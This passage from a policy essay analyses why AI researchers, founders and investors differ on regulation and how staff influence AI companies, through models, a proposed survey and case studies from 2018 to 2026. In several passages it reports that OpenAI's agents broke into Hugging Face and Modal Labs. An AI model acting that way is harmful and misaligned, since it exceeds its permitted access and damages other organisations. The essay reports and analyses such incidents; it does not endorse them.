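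Large financial commitments make it harder for a company to slow down alone. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If it slowed down while OpenAI did not, it would still owe most of that money but might lose the customers it was counting on to cover it.

Shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse for Anthropic, because ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote its founders and force them into a race. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, an independent trust elects most of the board, and the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects.

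On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. If he keeps this promise when it costs Anthropic a lot of money, the table above is the wrong model of Anthropic. But the promise may be narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic could keep it by delaying its own unsafe models, without slowing down whenever its rivals' progress looks dangerous. Companies do sometimes stop alone, since Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training, but a short pause after an accident costs a company much less than falling permanently behind.

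#### When a company only needs reassurance

Some leaders might dislike racing against a company that is holding back, because they care about safety or their reputation. To represent this, change the payoff from racing against such a company from 4 to 2. Holding back is then the better reply to a company that holds back, and racing is still the better reply to one that races. If *q* is the probability that the other company holds back, holding back pays 3*q* and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when

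3*q* > *q* + 1, or *q* > ½

These companies would hold back without the threat of a fine if each had good evidence that the other was more likely than not to do the same. Inspections or monitoring of computing centres might supply that evidence. In the original table, evidence would not be enough, since each company would rather race even if it were certain that the other would stop. The tools that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for could include monitoring as well as penalties.

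#### What competition leaves unexplained

New York's AI law applies to every large developer that does business there, so following it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to its American rivals. Competition between American companies is therefore a poor reason to oppose the law. Competition with China is a better reason, because a New York law can't bind a company that operates only in China, and Axios notes that US companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to Chinese developers. But this argument applies equally to a strict federal law, and Leading the Future says it would accept such a law in place of state laws.

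A chief executive can also endorse a worldwide agreement to limit everyone when nobody expects it to happen, get credit for responsibility and continue as before. Support for a specific bill with inspections and penalties would be more convincing than support for the idea of coordination.

Competition suggests that founders and academics should disagree most about rules for a single company or country, and least about rules for everyone. A founder would lose customers if her company slowed down alone, so she has a very strong commercial reason, which a professor lacks, to prefer a worldwide limit to one on her company. Existing surveys can't show whether the disagreement follows this pattern, because their questions about regulation don't specify whom it would cover.

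### Knowledge

Researchers know more than investors about how AI systems work, but knowing more can make people less sure. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) examined how close knowledge of a technology affects confidence in it, using cases that included ballistic missile guidance systems. MacKenzie argued that it is too simple to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most and everyone else to fear it.

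In his account, people who build a technology are fairly uncertain about it because they have seen the failed tests and the judgements behind the published figures. People one step removed, such as managers or buyers, are committed to the technology but did not produce the evidence. They see mostly the results and are more confident. People further away, who may distrust the organisations involved, are uncertain again. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore has a trough in the middle.

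Founders without a research background and venture investors plausibly belong in the trough, because they commit money to AI but don't run the experiments themselves. Andreessen's manifesto reads as though he has few doubts. Views on regulation also fit the pattern. In Pew Research Center's survey, similar majorities of AI experts and the public worried more about too little regulation than too much. Many of the best-known investors, who are closer to the research than the public but further from it than the experts, worry more about too much.

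Money could also explain why experts and the public hold similar views, because most academics and members of the public don't own large stakes in AI companies. The similarity counts against the simpler theory that researchers want regulation because they understand the technology. If technical knowledge led people to want regulation, the public should be much less likely to want it.

O'Donovan and colleagues tested a version of MacKenzie's idea and concluded that the people closest to AI were more uncertain. Their survey does show a wide range of opinion. For example, a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. But researchers can disagree with one another even if each is completely sure, so a range of opinion doesn't by itself show uncertainty. The study also compared researchers with the public, not with investors, so it had no data on the group in the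 trough.

The comparison with the public does fit the far end of MacKenzie's graph, since people far from the technology were much less impressed by it. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public in a British government survey.

Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at frontier companies, who are closest to the most advanced systems, and found them more confident than academics that AI could take over AI research. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton both helped build modern AI, yet they have reached opposite conclusions, and each has sounded very sure of his own. Few of the venture investors in Reframe Venture's survey thought their own firm was good at assessing AI risks, which doesn't suggest overconfidence, though those investors may not be typical.

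Part of the trouble is that "confidence in AI" can mean either believing that it works or being comfortable relying on it. A buyer who is sure a missile will hit its target has both kinds of confidence, but someone can have the first kind in AI without the second. Amodei told Big Technology that he was "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast", and he worries because of that belief. A researcher who doubts that AI will improve much may see less need for regulation than one who is sure it will.

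Uncertainty doesn't lead to any particular policy either. One uncertain researcher might want safety tests because nobody knows what the next model will do, while another might want to wait because it's unclear which tests would be useful. Their choice depends on how much risk they will accept, and studying neural networks doesn't determine that.

#### Researchers are not experts on everything a law involves

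Someone can also accept that researchers understand AI best and still deny that they know which laws would work. A rule reduces risk only if several things are true at once. Let *r* be the chance of a disaster without the rule, *e* the chance that companies obey the rule and officials enforce it, and *k* the chance that obeying it would prevent the disaster. Then, roughly:

Δ*p* = *r* × *e* × *k*

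With *r* at 5%, *e* at 50% and *k* at 40%, the rule lowers the risk by one percentage point, the figure in the share-ownership example. Researchers can help estimate *r*, and even more so *k*, since they know what a safety test can detect. Lawyers and former regulators know more about *e*, and economists and founders about the cost *c*. If a researcher is right about *r* but thinks enforcement is twice as likely as it is, she will overestimate the rule's benefit twofold.

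The dispute over SB 1047 was partly about law. Fei-Fei Li worried about who would be liable for modified copies of a model, which depended on the bill's wording and how courts would read it. Li had no special training in law, and neither did Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill. Their expertise was more relevant to whether a model could cause catastrophic harm.

This objection weakens researchers' authority without strengthening that of investors. A founder may know exactly what a reporting duty would cost her company, but she has a reason to exaggerate the figure and may know little about enforcement. The objection also doesn't explain why the groups disagree. People with equally little knowledge of law could make errors in either direction, so something else would have to explain why researchers lean towards regulation and investors lean away from it.

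### Who gets heard

Some of the difference may arise because surveys report what the typical researcher thinks, while news reports and policy papers mostly show what the most outspoken founders and investors think.

Let *R* be the average opposition to regulation among researchers, *F* the average among founders and *P* the average among the prominent founders whom the public hears. The usual comparison measures *P* − *R*, which has two parts:

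*P* − *R* = (*F* − *R*) + (*P* − *F*)

The term *F* − *R* is the real difference between the groups. The term *P* − *F* is only the difference between prominent founders and other founders, and it would exist even if founders and researchers had the same range of views.

Selective news coverage can make two groups with the same views look far apart. Suppose researchers and founders both average 50 on a scale from 0 (wants much more regulation) to 100 (wants none), and each group's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the founders who appear in the news are the 10% most opposed to regulation, their average is about 85. A reader who compares them with a survey of researchers would see a gap of about 35 points.

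The bias depends on who speaks up. If founders at both ends of the scale were equally prominent, the average of the views heard would still be 50, though founders would look more divided than they are. But there is reason to expect an imbalance, because people who expect a law to cost them billions have more reason to campaign than people who would hardly notice it, and the richest can buy advertisements.

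Donation totals can misrepresent what most investors think. If 999 investors each gave $1,000 to support a law and one gave $100 million to oppose it, 99% of the money would go towards opposing the law even though 99.9% of the investors supported it. Most of Leading the Future's money came from one firm and its founders, so its total is very weak evidence of the average venture investor's views.

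The evidence suggests that ordinary founders hold milder views than prominent ones. In Broockman and colleagues' 2017 survey, more founders wanted stricter rules than looser ones for three new technologies combined. This result can't show the value of *F* today, but it is a reason not to assume that *F* equals *P*.

Prominent researchers can mislead in the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate public debate about AI and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. Few of their respondents named existential risk as their main worry, but it gets far more coverage than that would suggest. Someone who heard only Hinton's interviews would probably overestimate how many researchers rank extinction as their top concern, while someone who heard only LeCun's would underestimate how many take it seriously.

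#### A survey that could separate the explanations

A better survey would ask every group the same questions in the same weeks. It would draw random samples of academic AI researchers, company researchers, founders of AI companies, and partners at venture funds that have recently invested in AI. Staff at frontier companies would need a separate sample, because a general sample of company researchers would include too few of them. The list of founders should include people whose companies failed, since they also know what complying with rules is like. There may be too few researcher-founders to sample, so the organisers should invite all of them and report their answers separately. A sample of the public would show which group's views are unusual.

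About 400 responses from each group would give a margin of error of roughly seven points on the difference between two groups. At a 15% response rate, getting that many would mean inviting nearly 2,700 people per group. The invitation should not mention risk or regulation. A $50 payment might persuade a doctoral student but not a venture investor, so the organisers could instead offer to donate a larger sum to a charity of each respondent's choice.

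Survey questions should describe specific rules, such as mandatory reporting, testing before release or a temporary halt to training. They should ask separately about safety research and about who should enforce the rules. Small random changes to the wording would help distinguish between the explanations for why the groups' views differ.

| Explanation | What the survey would vary or measure | Result that would support it |
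|---|---|---|
| Money | Whether the rule costs companies 0.1%, 5% or 20% of their value; the size of each person's stake, in broad bands | Higher costs reduce support most among people with large stakes |
| Competition | Whether the rule covers one company, all US companies or all companies worldwide | Founders and company staff prefer the worldwide rule much more strongly than academics do |
| Knowledge | Ranges that respondents are 90% sure contain next year's results on named safety tests; factual questions about an existing law | Investors give narrower ranges than researchers and miss more often; people who know the law judge it differently |
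| Who gets heard | Answers from people who often appear in the news or testify to legislators | Prominent founders and investors oppose rules more than others in the same group |

Asking respondents for their own estimates of Δ*p* would also show whether money changes beliefs. If people with large stakes gave lower estimates than colleagues with similar jobs but smaller stakes, that would be a sign of wishful thinking. However, people who expect few disasters may also be more willing to keep their shares.

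Prominence is the hardest thing to study anonymously, because a journalist could identify a famous investor from a few details. The organisers could select prominent people by a fixed rule, such as how many times each had testified in the past two years, send them a separate link to the same questionnaire, and publish only the group's averages. They should also randomly pick a few hundred people who ignored the survey invitation, offer them much more money and ask just two of the questions. If the founders who answered only after the larger offer were friendlier to regulation than those who answered at once, the original responses would have overstated founders' opposition, even if the survey had been sent to a random sample of founders.

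## Whether technical staff change their companies' political positions

A researcher who disagrees with her employer about regulation can argue inside the company, sign a public letter, resign, or take her evidence to a regulator. Someone who hasn't joined yet can turn the job down. If any of these methods works, a frontier company's public position partly reflects its researchers' views, which makes it harder to contrast the companies with the researchers.

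### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the usual framework for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Voice includes internal arguments, open letters and reports to regulators, while exit includes resigning and refusing a job offer.

Managers listen more carefully to objections from people who might leave. But actual departures can weaken internal dissent, because the people who care most about a problem often leave first. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping unhappy members in the organization long enough to argue.

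Hirschman also observed that people can't always escape an organization's problems by leaving. A driver who dislikes one make of car can buy another, but a researcher who thinks her employer may cause a global disaster would suffer from it wherever she worked. She therefore has a reason to stay and argue, even if she rarely wins. Hirschman worried that such people stay too long. Colleagues get used to having an official dissenter, hear him out and discount what he says because they expected it.

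*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They complained that leaders listened attentively, promised to change and then did nothing. According to the blog, they already knew about AI's risks when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies.

#### Why scarce skills matter

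Few people can improve the most advanced models. Competition for the best of these people pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers.

Suppose a concession to staff would cost a company *C*. If the company refuses, each of *n* unhappy employees becomes more likely to leave, by Δ*q*, and each departure costs the company *D*. A company that cares only about money should concede when

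*C* < *n* × Δ*q* × *D*

In an illustrative case, a company's position makes 50 elite researchers, each worth $200 million to the company, two percentage points more likely to leave. The company's expected loss is $200 million. For 50 equally angry office staff who would cost $100,000 each to replace, the expected loss is $100,000. A few researchers can therefore have more influence than a petition with a thousand names, and staff should win inexpensive demands more often than expensive ones.

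In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public and internal pressure has achieved a lot for the little effort people have put into it. He attributes this to the companies' fear of losing talent and to the many people inside them who want to do the right thing. The second reason matters because a sympathetic executive may agree to a change that would fail a cost-benefit test.

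### A test for influence

Employees who campaigned for a change have a reason to claim credit for it, and executives have a reason to say they would have made it anyway. A case is good evidence of staff influence if it meets four conditions:

1. The company's earlier position is known.
2. Staff acted before the position changed.
3. The change cost the company something.
4. No other cause would have been enough.

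The third condition excludes gestures. The fourth is usually the hardest to meet, because employees, customers, journalists and legislators often react to the same event. Staff may have made a difference even in a case that fails the test. The test also misses any position that a company never adopted because executives expected staff to object.

| Case | What staff did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
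| Project Maven (Google) | Letter against a military contract, April 2018 | Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew |
| Altman's dismissal (OpenAI) | Threat to resign, November 2023 | Altman returned within days |
| Non-disparagement terms (OpenAI) | A departing researcher refused to sign, 2024 | OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 |
| SB 1047 (OpenAI) | Statement supporting the bill, September 2024 | OpenAI remained opposed |
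| Military use (OpenAI) | *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, then amended it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Letter, July 2026 | Both companies endorsed it within hours |
| Super PAC gift (OpenAI's president) | Internal criticism, 2026 | Brockman dropped a second gift |
| State AI bills (OpenAI) | Internal argument, 2026 | OpenAI backed bills in Illinois and California |

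### Four cases from 2018 to 2024

#### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google told staff that it would let the contract expire, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

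The change cost Google potential business. The contract was small by Google's standards, but managers had hoped it would lead to larger ones. That October, Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the new principles.

Academics and journalists had also criticised the project, but much of what they knew came from employees. Google's managers had shown no sign of wanting to leave the project before staff objected. This case meets all four conditions about as well as any real case could.

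The victory was limited, though. Google's principles still allowed other military work, and in February 2025 the company dropped its promise not to build weapons. Employees had also changed what Google sold rather than which laws it supported.

#### The staff revolt that restored Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, had led the effort to remove him (Fortune, 2024). Hundreds of employees showed their support for Altman over the following weekend (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*). More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

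This is the clearest demonstration of staff power in the industry. The board had made its position public, it reversed after staff threatened to leave, and the directors lost their seats. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, but much of Microsoft's leverage came from its offer to hire the staff. Investors could have withheld money, but the board also risked having almost nobody left to run the company. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that even after Altman's return, experts warned that OpenAI might lose talent.

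It is harder to say what the signers wanted. Many admired Altman, but a planned sale of employees' shares was also at risk if the company collapsed. Some may have signed because their colleagues had. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter compared the letter to the Anticharter, a declaration that people in communist Czechoslovakia signed for fear of losing their jobs. The comparison is harsh, and a forum comment isn't evidence of what employees felt, but about nine in ten employees signed, so anyone who didn't would have been easy to notice.

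When OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 to get their chief executive back, they strengthened a founder against a board that was supposed to put the company's nonprofit mission ahead of profit. The effect of staff power therefore depends on what the staff want, which isn't necessarily caution or regulation.

#### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024, the company released most former employees from such agreements and said it would not take back equity they had earned.

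Staff and the press together probably caused the change. Kokotajlo refused to sign before the terms changed, and the earlier terms are known because journalists published them. His private refusal probably wouldn't have been enough on its own, but journalists probably wouldn't have had much to report if everyone had signed quietly.

The change cost OpenAI little money, but it removed a way of keeping critics quiet. The letter *A Right to Warn* appeared less than two weeks later, so it can't have caused the change, though the new terms may have made it easier for former employees to sign. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. This response fell well short of the letter's four principles.

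#### OpenAI and SB 1047

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and argued that Congress should regulate the risks instead. It didn't change its position when some of its employees publicly supported the bill in September.

Staff had much less leverage than in the 2023 revolt because the signers of the statement were spread across several companies and didn't threaten to resign. To agree, OpenAI would have had to accept a law it considered costly, and it risked little by refusing. The bargaining formula predicts that staff would fail under these conditions, although OpenAI's executives may also have believed their own argument for federal regulation.

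### The cases from 2026

#### Military use

Altman told staff that OpenAI supported the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided*. The company then made its own agreement with the Pentagon and amended it within days to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly.

Staff pressure may explain the amendment, but customers had also protested, and OpenAI gave up little by clarifying the wording. Altman said he shared the limits, but that doesn't show that employees changed his mind. OpenAI also made its agreement while the Pentagon was still in conflict with Anthropic, even though the letter's signers had asked for solidarity.

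Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms before employees of other companies wrote the letter, so the letter can't explain the refusal. But Curi reports that Anthropic's own researchers later complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If the researchers stopped executives from accepting weaker limits, they had influence even though the company's public position stayed the same.

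#### The endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier*

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within hours of its publication, but this does not show that technical staff changed either company's position.

On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had already asked for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported, so it did not have to change its position to support the letter. OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it was not responding to an unexpected demand when it endorsed the letter. Neither company had to stop any training to give its support.

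OpenAI also had a strong reason to want such tools. On 21 July, a week before the letter, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. US government restrictions were another possible reason. Nolan reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A company in that situation might prefer an agreed system for slowing down over unpredictable orders from officials.

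The companies gave up more by pausing training than by making the endorsements. In a later article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) attributed these pauses partly to growing concern among staff. The accidents are again another possible cause, and would probably have been enough on their own, since a company whose models have broken into other firms needs to find out why. But employees may have affected how long the pauses lasted or how much they covered.

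#### Brockman's super PAC gift

Greg Brockman's plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million led to the best documented dispute over an executive's politics. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft blog post on the company's political views, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages. The published post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, said that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represented OpenAI's views.

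OpenAI initially answered the criticism by distancing itself from the super PAC Leading the Future, while Brockman's pledge stood. That response left out part of the story. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. People in AI policy circles also thought he had picked one of its two leaders, which neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied when asked.

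Employees continued to object, warning that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to competitors such as Anthropic, according to a summary of the leaked messages in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026). Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make the second gift. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he called the matter "so much of a distraction".

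This case easily meets the first two conditions. Staff influence is the most direct explanation for the change, since employees had named the donation as the problem and Brockman told them why he dropped it. Public criticism and OpenAI's turn towards federal safety rules may have contributed, but it isn't clear that either would have been enough.

Brockman's decision to keep the $25 million affected Leading the Future less than it seems, because the committee still had plenty of money. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in late October that the committee was still spending millions on congressional races. Employees changed what Brockman did with his own money, but they could not get back the $25 million he had already given.

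#### State bills

OpenAI's recent support for state laws is a more important change, because it concerns the company's own policy. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged much internal debate but said the advance of its technology ultimately determined its policy.

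Independent audits would cost money and could delay a release, so the change meets the third condition better than endorsing a letter does. However, Curi's sources also said that companies had begun to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible. A company that supports a bill late in the legislative process can gain goodwill from the people who will write the next one while giving up little.

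Some OpenAI employees supported state regulation both in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, and in 2026, but the company changed its position only in 2026, so their support can't explain the change by itself. In between, OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, public opposition to AI had grown, and top researchers had become much more valuable. Any of these could have made executives more likely to listen to staff. Staff may therefore be able to change a company's position, but only when events have already made the old one harder to defend.

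A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company and that it was no longer a leader in policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The source's remark shows that policymakers notice the internal disputes, but someone who wanted OpenAI to oppose regulation would have a reason to blame its staff.

#### A position that staff could not see

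Employees can only oppose a policy they know about. In autumn 2026, Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal AI bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to stop a company training a model, and would have to prove to one federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent tests or incident reports.

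Wiblin acknowledged that Anthropic had reason to fear giving the Trump administration wide discretion, since some officials had been hostile to the company. But he thought the draft would leave Anthropic largely free to decide when to stop. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws, and Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better.

Wiblin gives most of the credit to public criticism and urges Anthropic's employees to add to it, so the episode is weak evidence of staff influence. It does show that a company can develop a detailed position before most of its researchers have a chance to object, which limits their influence. The draft would also have overridden much of what the states had passed, which complicates Anthropic's reputation as the frontier company that wants regulation.

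### Resignations and firings

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on training models for a few months after doing similar work at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no competitor would be as careful.

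Researchers had resigned with public warnings before. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week in February. Coxon's resignation was unusual because of how colleagues who stayed reacted. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

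Coxon's resignation therefore led people with more authority than he had to speak up. It is less clear whether it changed the company's policy. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* later that month, but he had signed the July letter and asked for mandatory testing well before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but the test can't detect that.

David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, left later in September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules, so his article can't have caused that change.

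#### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the allegations concerned their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and that all three had recently posted about AI safety. The headline of Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) links the three researchers to the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

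The three disputed the dismissals in an open letter a week later. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had followed the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive. They denied being the source of a news report about OpenAI's new model designs. They also asked the company to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company.

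OpenAI replied that it had found a more serious breach of trust than the letter described, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In the same statement, it repeated its commitment to outside assessors and agreed with the researchers that people must remain able to monitor advanced models (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

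The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Wiblin thought OpenAI's reasons were weak, as the researchers described them, and noted that the company did not say exactly what the larger breach was. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the firings began with a leak investigation, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect secrets, it could also have used that reason against people it found troublesome.

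The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Researchers who don't know which contacts with outside evaluators will get them fired may avoid all contact. This matters for policy because outside evaluators, and the auditors that some new laws require, depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

### How companies influence their staff

Employees and companies often agree because the companies have influenced who works there and what employees can safely say. The simplest way they do this is through hiring. People who think a company's work is indefensible rarely apply, and managers prefer candidates who believe in its mission. At Anthropic, that mission includes the argument Coxon described, that a careful company should be at the front of the race because someone less careful would be there otherwise. People who are very frightened of AI can still accept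 this argument, so a company can hire employees who agree with it without hiring optimists.

Shares give employees a financial reason to agree, and they also make leaving expensive, because employees usually earn them over several years. Someone who resigns loses the shares that have not yet vested, as Coxon did at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's terms before May 2024, Kokotajlo also risked the shares that had vested. If *U* is the value of a person's unvested shares and *V* the value of the vested ones, the cost was:

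- *U* for someone who left and stayed quiet
- up to *U* + *V* for someone who left and refused to promise silence

Dropping the non-disparagement terms removed the threat to *V*, but *U* remains. *U* also grows when the share price rises, so a successful company can keep dissatisfied employees without threatening them.

Coxon's later comments illustrate how attractive this money is. At Stanford in November, he called the OpenAI shares he still owned "blood money" but said he was reluctant to part with them because he liked money. A few days later he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, he said only political action would slow the companies down.

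Confidentiality terms restrict employees even when no money is at stake. A researcher can say she is worried but may not be able to describe the test result that worries her, while executives can choose which results to publish. Legislators who hear her conclusion without the evidence can easily dismiss it as speculation.

#### What happens when dissenters leave

When employees leave, the balance of opinion among a company's staff can change even if nobody changes their mind. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, left the company. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced her departure soon afterwards, according to Fortune. All three could then criticise OpenAI more freely, but they could no longer argue in its meetings.

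A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 30% of a company's staff disagree with its policy. Each year, 20% of these dissenters leave but only 5% of everyone else does. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of its new employees are dissenters too. If *d* is the share of dissenters this year, the share next year is

*d*′ = 0.8*d* + 0.3 × [0.2*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*)]

The first term is the dissenters who stay, and the second is the dissenters among the new hires. After five years, the dissenters' share falls from 30% to about 18%. If the company also hires people more likely to agree with it, so that only 15% of new hires are dissenters, it falls to about 14%.

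A survey at the end of those five years would find a much more contented staff, and the company might conclude that it had persuaded them. The same process could affect comparisons between company researchers and academics. Researchers who distrust AI companies may have left one for a university, which would widen the gap in trust that Pew Research Center found.

In the model, neither the company's policy nor the reasons for dissent change. In 2026, new accidents gave staff who had been content a reason to worry, so dissent could grow even as dissenters left. A departure can also persuade those who stay, as Coxon's may have done. But without such events, steady departures weaken dissent inside the company every year.

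### Whistleblower protection

Employees who can report a danger without losing their jobs don't have to choose between staying silent and resigning. But most US whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, a limit that *A Right to Warn* criticizes.

#### Federal law

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

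The bill would ban retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. A vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. A violation includes breaking federal law or failing to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety. The bill would therefore protect employees who report serious dangers that break no law, a protection the 2024 signers complained was missing.

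If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many of them have promised to investigate AI companies. But some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel to protect their own authority, so even a friendlier Congress may not act quickly.

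Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some extra federal protection, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about a serious safety problem, an employee who reported it might be covered. Someone who reported a danger that the company had honestly disclosed probably would not be.

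#### California law

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report safety concerns. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The protections cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

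The employee can take such a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it. This requirement resembles part of the second principle in *A Right to Warn*, but the channel proposed in that letter would also reach an independent expert organisation.

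The AI law is narrower than the federal bill. A researcher like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not count as someone responsible for managing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reported illegal conduct, but not necessarily if he reported a danger that was legal. The AI law also doesn't protect independent contractors.

Neither the California law nor the federal bill clearly protects people who share information with a private safety organisation. The California law probably covers the jobs held by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, but the company's allegations concerned contact with an outside evaluator, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Their reports to executives might be protected, depending on what the reports contained.

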